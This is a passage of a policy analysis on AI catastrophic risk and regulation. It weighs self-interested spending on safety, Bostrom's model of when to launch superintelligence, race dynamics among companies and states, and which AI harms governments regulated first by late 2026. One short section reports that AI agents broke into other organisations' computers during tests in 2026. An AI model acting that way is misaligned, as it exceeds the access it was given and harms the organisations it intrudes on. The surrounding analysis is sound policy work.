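### A catastrophe would kill the people who could prevent it

EPA estimated that Americans already alive would account for about 1 percent of the deaths the ozone treaty would prevent. By contrast, if AI killed everyone in 2040, roughly four in five of the dead would be people alive today, including the developers, their investors and the ministers who had decided against regulation. Hardly any other danger would fall so heavily on the same generation and the same countries that would pay to prevent it. On this view, governments should be willing to act even if they care only about their own citizens alive today.

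Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculated how much a society that cared only about itself should spend to survive. American agencies value avoiding one death at about $10 million. Removing a 1 percent chance of death is therefore worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's national income per head (about $85,000). If that risk fell somewhere in the next twenty years, Americans could spend 5 to 6 percent of national income every year to remove it and break even.

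Jones's central case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction from AI within about ten years, half of which no amount of spending can remove. Spending a full year's national income would remove half of the rest. Jones calculates that society should then spend 15.8 percent of its income every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Across ten million combinations of assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of income a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

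These figures look too high on Jones's own assumptions. In the central case, spending a year's national income costs each person $85,000 and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000. The model seems to measure income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years, which would overvalue each life about tenfold.

The argument would still hold if the risk were larger. At a risk of 5 percent, the same spending would remove 1.25 percentage points, worth $125,000 a person. It would also hold if the first safety measures were cheap and effective, which is plausible, since a year's national income would be a very high price for removing a quarter of a point. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as admitting that he can't give the exact right number.

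Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid extinction, even when the risk is around 1 percent, but that it spends close to nothing on AI safety research.

A country's interest in survival is a poor guide to a company's. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff and counts only their lives. At the American value of $10 million per life, it would value a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of extinction at $500 million. For the world's eight billion people, at a tenth of that value per life, the same cut is worth $80 trillion. The staff would be among the victims, but they would bear less than a millionth of the harm. An engineer whose resignation would lower the risk by one in a million would give up her salary for a reduction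 in risk worth $10 to her. Olson's problem of the household and the lobbying firm therefore remains even when people's own lives are at risk.

### What waiting costs people now alive

Protecting the ozone layer mostly meant paying more for refrigerators and air conditioners. Restraint on AI might also mean that people die who could have been saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) begins with the fact that 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, might cure most of the diseases that kill them and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

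Suppose people have *L* years left on average without superintelligence and *S* years if a launch succeeds, and that the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*)·*S* is greater than *L*, or

*x* < 1 − *L* / *S*.

Bostrom sets *L*, remaining life expectancy without a launch, at 40 years. For *S*, remaining life expectancy after a successful launch, he assumes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives about 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy if the risk of universal death is below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97 percent. If success adds only 20 years, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

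AI could also be launched later, and safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, waiting another year is worthwhile roughly when it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the chance of dying of something else that year times the chance that a launch would succeed. For someone with 40 years left, the chance of dying is 2.5 percent a year. If a launch today had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, waiting a year would have to lower that chance by about two percentage points.

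### Who bears the delay

People differ widely from the average, so this comparison uses an old person with 10 years left to live, a person with the average 40 and a young person with 60. In the last three rows of the table, the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and falls each year by a twentieth of its current level.

| | Old (10 years left) | Average (40 years left) | Young (60 years left) |
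|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk worth taking if success brings 1,400 years | 99.3% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| The same, with later years discounted at 3% | 76% | 44% | 34% |
| Highest risk worth taking if success adds 20 years | 67% | 33% | 25% |
| Best time to wait before launch (1,400 years, no discounting) | None | 9 years | 15 years |
| Chance of surviving until and through a launch today | 50% | 50% | 50% |
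| The same, for a launch in nine years | 28% | 55% | 59% |

With 1,400 undiscounted years to gain, all three people would accept an enormous risk, because 10 and 60 remaining years are both tiny by comparison. They disagree much more about timing. A nine-year delay suits the average person but nearly halves the old person's chance of living to see a success, since most people with 10 years left would die waiting.

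The model also understates how long the young could wait, because it assumes that each person's annual risk of death stays constant. For someone with 60 years left, that risk is 1.7 percent, while the actual risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country is below 0.1 percent.

Restraint on AI divides the generations much as a carbon tax does. Older people would bear most of the burden, and younger people would get most of the protection. Bostrom adds that the sick and the poor should also prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not survive a long wait. Populations in poor countries are younger on average, which favors waiting, but he thinks their shorter life expectancy outweighs this.

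### Objections to Bostrom's model

The calculation assumes that everyone would get the longer life. If half the world did, and nobody knew in advance which half, the threshold would fall only from 97 percent to 94 percent. But someone who knows the treatment will never reach them should accept no risk. Bostrom accepts that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but leaves this out because the paper is about timing.

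Bostrom does consider fairness between people of different ages. Giving extra weight to the worst off usually favours an earlier launch, since the old and the sick are worse off than most. The view that about seventy years make a full life favours a later one, since it gives priority to young people who have not had theirs. Bostrom replies that old age seems to have little to offer mainly because it brings illness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

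The 1,400-year figure is a second weak point. Bostrom calls it conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the average person's threshold depends heavily on it. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the threshold drops from 97 percent to 44 percent, because centuries far in the future then count for almost nothing. Bostrom accepts that discounting usually favours a longer wait in his model, but adds that it can favour a shorter one if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer.

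Growiec and Prettner use the same discount rate and reach a threshold of just 0.28 percent, although they assume that AI would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year. The results probably differ because extra wealth is worth less and less to people who are already rich, while extra years of healthy life keep their value for longer. Jones reports a similar result from his earlier work, in which fairly large risks became worth taking once he assumed that AI would reduce mortality.

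Bostrom also considers the case that medicine might improve without superintelligence. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait would lead to fewer deaths than a 10-year wait would now.

Bostrom largely agrees with his critics that some delay is worthwhile for the sake of safety. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers could study the actual system instead of guessing about it. The plan works only if the first developer to reach that stage is able to pause when it has the most to lose by doing so.

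Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to Bostrom's whole approach. He argues that most people care about their descendants and humanity's survival, and would think it mad to risk everyone's death for a thousand years of life. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

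Bostrom sets future generations aside at the outset and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because some grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake, while those grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents' sake. This doesn't answer Haggstrom's point about people not yet born, who have nothing to gain from haste. His model counts extinction as eight billion separate deaths and assigns no value to everything that would have come after them. It is useful for estimating what self-interest alone would support, but it is a poor guide to what a government should do.

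### Companies that share a danger and race anyway

People who are competing may not slow down even if they would all prefer to. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2026 that slower progress could give safety research an extra year or two. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies in this position as they move from AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, it would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate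 a mechanism and are not predictions.

Each company counts only its own third of the harm, and loses a quarter of a percent of the value of its prospects for every month it waits. If it weighed only these two things, it would accept a month's delay that cut the total hazard by at least 0.75 percent. At racing speed, a month's delay cuts the hazard by 8.3 percent, eleven times as much. So the companies would slow down voluntarily if they were not also competing for a prize that is likely to go to whoever arrives first.

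Gan then removes the competition but still has each company bear only its own share of the harm. This closes more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule when the starting risk is 75 percent, and 69 percent of the gap when it is 25 percent. Competition explains less of the gap if Gan first makes each company count the whole harm. Averaged over the two orders, competition explains 65 percent of the gap at the higher starting risk and 44 percent at the lower one.

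This suggests that low overlap isn't the main reason for a race among a few companies. But Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the companies in the model would race at the assumed speed. The calculation therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to make companies run such a risk knowingly. Real companies might instead race because they think the risk is small. The model also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everybody else, and the overlap is tiny once that harm is counted.

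In the model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan finds that such an accord can lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race. Even if every company had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the risk would fall only from 75 percent to 54 percent.

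### States that fear falling behind

A government can impose a common rule on its own companies, but not on those of a rival state. Suppose two countries would each lose 100 in a catastrophe, and each country that races adds five percentage points to the chance of it. If one gets ahead, it gains 8 and the other loses 8. Racing adds 5 to a country's own expected loss from catastrophe, but it either gains the country 8 or prevents a loss of 8, so each country races whatever the other does. Neither then gets ahead, and both face an expected loss of 10.

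If each racer added ten points instead of five, a country would spare itself a loss of 10 by stopping, and would do so even if its rival carried on. A shared danger can therefore lead a country to stop on its own, but only if its government believes that its own contribution to the danger is worse than falling behind.

A country that restrains AI alone may also delay the danger only briefly. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. After that, the danger would come from another country. Similarly, an American ban on CFCs alone would hardly have reduced ozone loss by 2100.

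Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether an extra year is enough. In his scenario, keeping the risk of catastrophe under roughly 1 percent a month requires safety research to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous. That would take at least 17 months even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the extra year gives the company 30 months for both. Gan finds this feasible if safety research is productive enough, but nobody has measured how productive it is.

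One plan that meets both limits lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise get from AI services over five years, and all of it in the first two. On these numbers, they would be giving up that value mainly for their own survival, and most people would probably consider it a small loss in exchange.

Rivalry can also make a badly designed pause dangerous. Bostrom warns that work might move to less cooperative states or into secret military programmes that an agreement exempts. He also fears that chips and methods would keep improving during a pause, so that progress would be sudden and more dangerous once the pause ended.

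### Uneven gains and disagreement about the risk

Most countries have no leading AI company. Their people would die in a global catastrophe like everyone else, but they would receive little of the profit and cannot slow the leaders down. Norway was in a similar position when British smoke caused acid rain there, although Norway knew how much acid was falling and these countries don't know how large the risk from AI is.

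Even within the leading countries, the gains from AI would be far more concentrated than the danger. A founder's shares would be worth billions and a nurse would get slightly better software, but both face the same chance of dying from AI. The founder may reasonably accept a risk that the nurse would refuse, even if both care equally about staying alive.

People who agree about everything else may also disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Forecasters in a tournament cited by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3 percent. In Jones's central case, spending a year's national income on safety was worthwhile if the risk was 5 percent but not if it was 1 percent. Two governments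 that cared equally about their citizens could therefore read the same research and choose opposite policies.

Measurements of the ozone hole over Antarctica settled much of the argument about ozone loss long before most of the cancers expected from it would appear. Nobody can measure the risk of losing control of AI in this way, and the companies that know the most about AI systems also have the most to gain from a low estimate.

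## Which AI harms have been regulated first

The order in which governments have regulated AI's harms is a first, weak test of the claim that near harms bring faster rules. If the claim is right, laws on fake sexual images and on chatbots that endanger children should have come before laws on catastrophes that nobody has yet suffered. By December 2026, some governments had followed that order and others hadn't.

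| Measure | Victims | Who pays first | Time from public harm to law | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US, May 2025) | People shown in intimate images without consent | Online platforms | 7½ years from the first AI-made cases, or about 1½ from the school cases of 2023 | Yes |
| Companion-chatbot law (California, October 2025) | Vulnerable users, especially children | Chatbot companies | 1 year from the first widely reported lawsuit | Yes |
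| Ban on AI-made intimate images (EU, July 2026) | As for the Take It Down Act | AI developers and app makers | 8½ years, or about six months from the Grok scandal | Yes, from December 2026 |
| Limit on AI-only firing decisions (California, 2026) | Employees | Employers | No clear starting date | Yes |
| Pause on data-centre grid approvals (Texas, August 2026) | Neighbours and electricity customers | Data-centre developers | Months after opposition spread | Yes, but temporary |
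| Duties on general-purpose models (EU, from August 2025) | Potentially everyone | Developers | Before a catastrophe | Yes |
| Frontier AI law (California, September 2025) | Potentially everyone | Largest developers | Before a catastrophe | Yes |
| RAISE Act (New York, December 2025) | Potentially everyone | Largest developers | Before a catastrophe | Yes, from January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Potentially everyone | Developers | Before a catastrophe | Yes |
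| White House accord (September 2026) | Potentially everyone | Six companies | Before a catastrophe | No |

The near harms in the first five rows mostly have low overlap between those who pay and those harmed. For example, when a platform removes intimate images of a schoolgirl, the cost falls on shareholders who have never met her. Overlap would be far higher in a catastrophe that killed everyone. If governments passed laws on intimate images quickly, that would therefore show that they respond to proximity. Quick laws on catastrophe would, if anything, support the overlap claim.

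### Sexual images made without consent

A deepfake is a fake image, video or recording of a real person, usually made with AI. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or deepfakes. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of receiving a notice (Thakker, 2026, *Regulating Deepfake Porn Impacts the Sex Work Industry*).

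The removal duty took full effect on 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces it. Newsroom America reported on 20 May that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) gives victims a way to complain when a platform misses the deadline.

As with leaded petrol, how quickly the law came depends on the date you count from. Face-swapped pornography became news in late 2017. Former partners had already been posting real intimate photographs for years, yet federal criminal law did not directly cover the practice until 2025, according to a law firm's guide, Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). In the autumn of 2023, American parents learned that boys were using "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, on their classmates.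 The harm had always been personal, but it now threatened almost any family with a teenager. Congress acted about a year and a half later.

Most other factors also favoured the Act. The House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Meta, Google and other large platforms supported it. The businesses with the most to lose were small. Legal 500 reports that nudify apps had 483 million downloads by April 2026 but only $122 million in lifetime revenue, or about 25 cents a download.

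Among sex workers who sell pictures online, those who pay and those harmed are largely the same people. They are at risk of deepfakes, and they lose income when a cautious platform deletes lawful material or closes their accounts. Thakker expects the Act to make platforms remove too much, partly because it doesn't require them to verify complaints. The Act also protects sex workers poorly, since removal systems recognise an image by a digital fingerprint that changes when somebody alters the picture slightly. Thakker finds that sex workers were largely absent from the public debate, so pressure from them did not lead Congress to pass the Act.

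Industry support disappears when a law covers the tool as well as the platform. Minnesota banned nudification technology, and in July 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the ban. Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, has no sympathy for the apps or xAI but thinks the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Victims are as near in Minnesota as in the rest of the country, so their nearness can't explain why a developer supported one law and xAI sued to block the other.

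### A European ban and a European delay

Around the start of 2026, Grok users produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, some of them children. European legislators responded by adding a ban on nudification apps to an amendment of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

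The EU's AI Act now bans marketing or using an AI system that creates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (as quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The Commission's guidelines on applying the ban are still a draft, open for comment until January 2027.

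The same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place. Developers were due to comply from August 2026 but now have until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts.

The victims' proximity alone does not explain why legislators sped up the rules on nudify apps and delayed those on high-risk systems. The people whom high-risk systems might treat unfairly are also living Europeans, and an unjust refusal of a job is a personal harm. Two other differences seem more important. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself knows that somebody has wronged her, while a rejected applicant rarely learns that software made the decision, let alone that it was biased. The high-risk duties would also have burdened thousands of ordinary companies, which had lobbied for more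 time, whereas hardly any respectable business depends on nudify apps.

### Two Californian laws in two weeks

California offers the closest comparison because its governor signed two laws two weeks apart, one on a distant harm and the other on a near one.

On 29 September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on frontier AI, the most capable models. It requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. On 13 October, he signed a law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, and must remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take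 a break.

The chatbot law came one year after a Florida mother sued a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, which is fast for any legislature. But the frontier law came slightly earlier, even though no catastrophe had happened. If proximity had a strong effect, the chatbot law should have come clearly before the frontier law.

Newsom's vetoes suggest that the cost to companies influenced which bills became law. In 2024 he vetoed an earlier frontier bill, opposed by Google, Meta and OpenAI, that would have required developers to build in a way to shut their models down and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. On the day he signed the chatbot law, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots unless the operator could show that they were not foreseeably harmful. In both cases, the bill he signed addressed the same danger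 to the same people as the one he vetoed, but was cheaper for companies.

The limit on AI-only firing also came after a broader bill failed. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill on automated decisions about workers, and a narrower measure followed in 2026. A worker who loses a job to a computer's error is an obvious victim, and having a person check the decision costs an employer little. The measure doesn't help a graduate whose first job no longer exists because AI does the work. That harm may affect many more people, but preventing it would cost far more.

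### The neighbours of data centres

On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the state's main electricity grid before any more could go ahead (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026, *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals*). In September he extended the pause to environmental permits. Residents have complained about noise, light, water and how close the sites are to their homes (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

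The Texas audit is the most expensive of the near-harm measures. Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, reports an estimate by the research firm BNEF that it could cost projects up to $15 billion. That is a large cost for a state to impose by order, but it would be spread over almost 50 gigawatts of planned demand, and SpaceX alone is planning a $24 billion data centre in Texas.

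The pause was also incomplete and, for environmental permits, short. In October, campaigners found that the state was still approving some construction permits. On 3 November Abbott lost his office to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt approvals until legislators passed new laws. Later that month state regulators resumed work on environmental permits, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, although the grid operator would not report its full findings until 10 December. Hinojosa takes office in January 2027, so the longer halt she promised has not begun.

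Local voters went further, passing 40 of the 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centres that Nazzaro and Frazin count for November 2026 in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. They also cite an NBC News exit poll in which 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

These results probably exaggerate how far national opinion has turned. *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues) puts the total at about 266,000 votes, or roughly 6,000 per measure, though the campaigning outlet More Perfect Union counts the measures differently. Places that organise a ballot on data centres probably disliked them already. *The Washington Post*, quoted in The Week's *Data centers*, pointed out that many measures were for financial guarantees or a temporary halt rather than a permanent ban.

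AI was a secondary issue in the election. Voters were more concerned about the economy, corruption and the state of democracy than about data centres. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology policy group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the vote was a referendum on President Trump and the economy. Still, 23 percent of voters in the NBC poll called data centres crucial to their choice for Congress, and KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) describes a wave of newly elected Democrats who have pledged to clamp down on them.

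The local votes on data centres fit the idea that rules come faster when the harm is nearby, but they fit poorly with the claim that rules come faster when those who pay are also those harmed. A township that turns away a data centre gives up some tax revenue and building work, but most of the cost falls on investors and AI users who live elsewhere and can't vote there. The residents who would be harmed can vote on the decision, unlike people downwind of a coal plant. Low overlap between payers and victims slows regulation when the payers decide, but it can speed regulation up when the victims decide.

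### Rules for a catastrophe that has not happened

At least four binding laws address catastrophic AI risk, which shows that governments can act before harm is close. Since August 2025 the EU has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control. California's frontier law followed in September. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 addresses the same kind of danger.

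All of these AI laws came before any AI catastrophe, whereas the main laws on ozone, lead and acid rain came after the damage had begun or scientists had shown how it would occur. Legislators who acted this early may have been thinking of their own safety as well as their voters'. They may also have wanted to be seen to act on a subject in the news, and we can't tell from the laws alone which it was.

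These laws make modest demands. They mostly require developers to write down their safety plans, follow them, and report serious incidents. None limits how fast a company may develop AI. The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the governor negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million. The European duties carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, less than half the maximum for intimate images. The higher maximum applies to every practice that the AI Act bans outright, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the two harms.

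The American federal government addressed the same risk with a voluntary agreement, the White House accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day the six companies signed it in September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. President Trump also signed an executive order that day. It mainly directs agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and puts no duties on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026). The law firm adds that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what courts consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

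The companies that signed the accord have since set deadlines, though nobody can fine a company for missing them. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in early December to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. A committee of each company's board "will aim" to review compliance by the same January date.

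The same federal government has a criminal statute covering intimate pictures, a near harm, but only a promise covering catastrophic harm from frontier models. This is the best evidence that proximity matters in AI law. Its obvious weakness is that limits on frontier models might slow the United States in its race with China, while removing intimate pictures does not.

### After the intrusions of 2026

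In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. These incidents gave policymakers a closer parallel to the ozone hole than they had before, because the break-ins were observed events rather than forecasts.

The accord came about two months later. The White House said its controls are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", so the intrusions probably influenced what the companies promised. Whether they changed what governments require is harder to show, because the European duties and the laws in California and New York were already in place, and the main federal response was still voluntary in December.

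The intrusions may have had little political effect because the direct victims were organisations and most voters lost nothing. An intrusion is a warning of a larger harm, but voters who doubt that harm can treat it as an ordinary computer security problem.

### Harm to oneself and harm to society

Surveys can show whether people want rules because they expect AI to hurt them. In a Pew Research Center report of April 2025, 43 percent of American adults thought AI was more likely to harm them personally than to benefit them, and 24 percent thought it was more likely to benefit them. When asked about the country, 35 percent expected AI's effect over the next twenty years to be negative and 17 percent expected it to be positive. The second question also let people answer that the good and bad effects would be equal, so the figures don't show that Americans fear more for themselves than for society.

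The gap is reversed for jobs. Pew found that 64 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but in a separate survey only 32 percent of workers expected it to reduce their own job opportunities.

Support for AI rules is broader than the fear of personal harm. Gallup reported in 2025 that 80 percent of Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. In Pew's survey, 43 percent expected AI to harm them. If the two surveys' respondents held similar views, at least 37 percent of the public wanted such rules without expecting AI to harm them, so personal fear is not necessary for support. Testing whether it makes support stronger would require asking the same people both questions and controlling for party, age and income.

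The wording of the Gallup question also made restraint sound cheap. "More slowly" is not a price.

Data centres may be the exception, because people who object to them mostly name effects on their own surroundings. Slade and colleagues cite a Gallup poll of March 2026 in which 70 percent of Americans disapproved of data centres and 72 percent of respondents gave environmental or quality-of-life reasons. But the campaigner Brendan Steinhauser told Nazzaro and Frazin that the buildings also symbolise voters' fear of losing their jobs to AI. A data centre is one of the few parts of the industry that voters can see or vote against, so some of the opposition may concern harms unrelated to water or noise.

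### Cost, party and industry

Four factors other than proximity could also explain why some harms were regulated first: compliance was cheap, both political parties agreed, the victims were clear, or the industry accepted regulation. All four apply to the Take It Down Act, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

Low cost to companies is the explanation that best fits the cases that can be compared. It explains why Newsom chose mild bills over strict ones on the same harm, as well as the smaller fines in New York and the European delay for high-risk systems. Its effect is hard to separate from that of industry support, since companies seldom fight a rule that costs them little. Anthropic, for example, endorsed California's 2025 frontier AI law.

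Texas is the hardest case to explain by the low cost of regulation. Its Republican governor, who had welcomed data centres, imposed a costly pause on them three months before an election. A better explanation is probably that the victims were easy to identify and came from both parties. No government has yet accepted a comparable cost to its own AI industry to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

Fraud shows that having clear and nearby victims isn't enough to bring quick regulation either. Americans sent the FTC more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of nearly $3.5 billion, according to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Public Comment On Whether To Update Rule On Impersonation* (2026). Criminals reach many victims through advertising tools that now write the text and generate the pictures. In December 2024 the agency dropped a proposal to hold businesses liable for knowingly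 supplying impostors with the means to deceive. In September 2026 it asked for comments on whether to make platforms responsible, the first step in an unusually slow procedure. It observed that platforms "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk". This would count as entrepreneurial politics in Wilson's grid, because the losses are spread across a million people while a few companies earn money from the advertisements.

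Ten measures from six governments are a very small sample, and they are not independent. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and publicity about the same apps prompted the rules on intimate images in Washington and Brussels. The table also omits nearly all the bills that failed. If legislatures have dropped as many bills on near harms as on distant ones, the apparent head start of rules on intimate images would mean much less.
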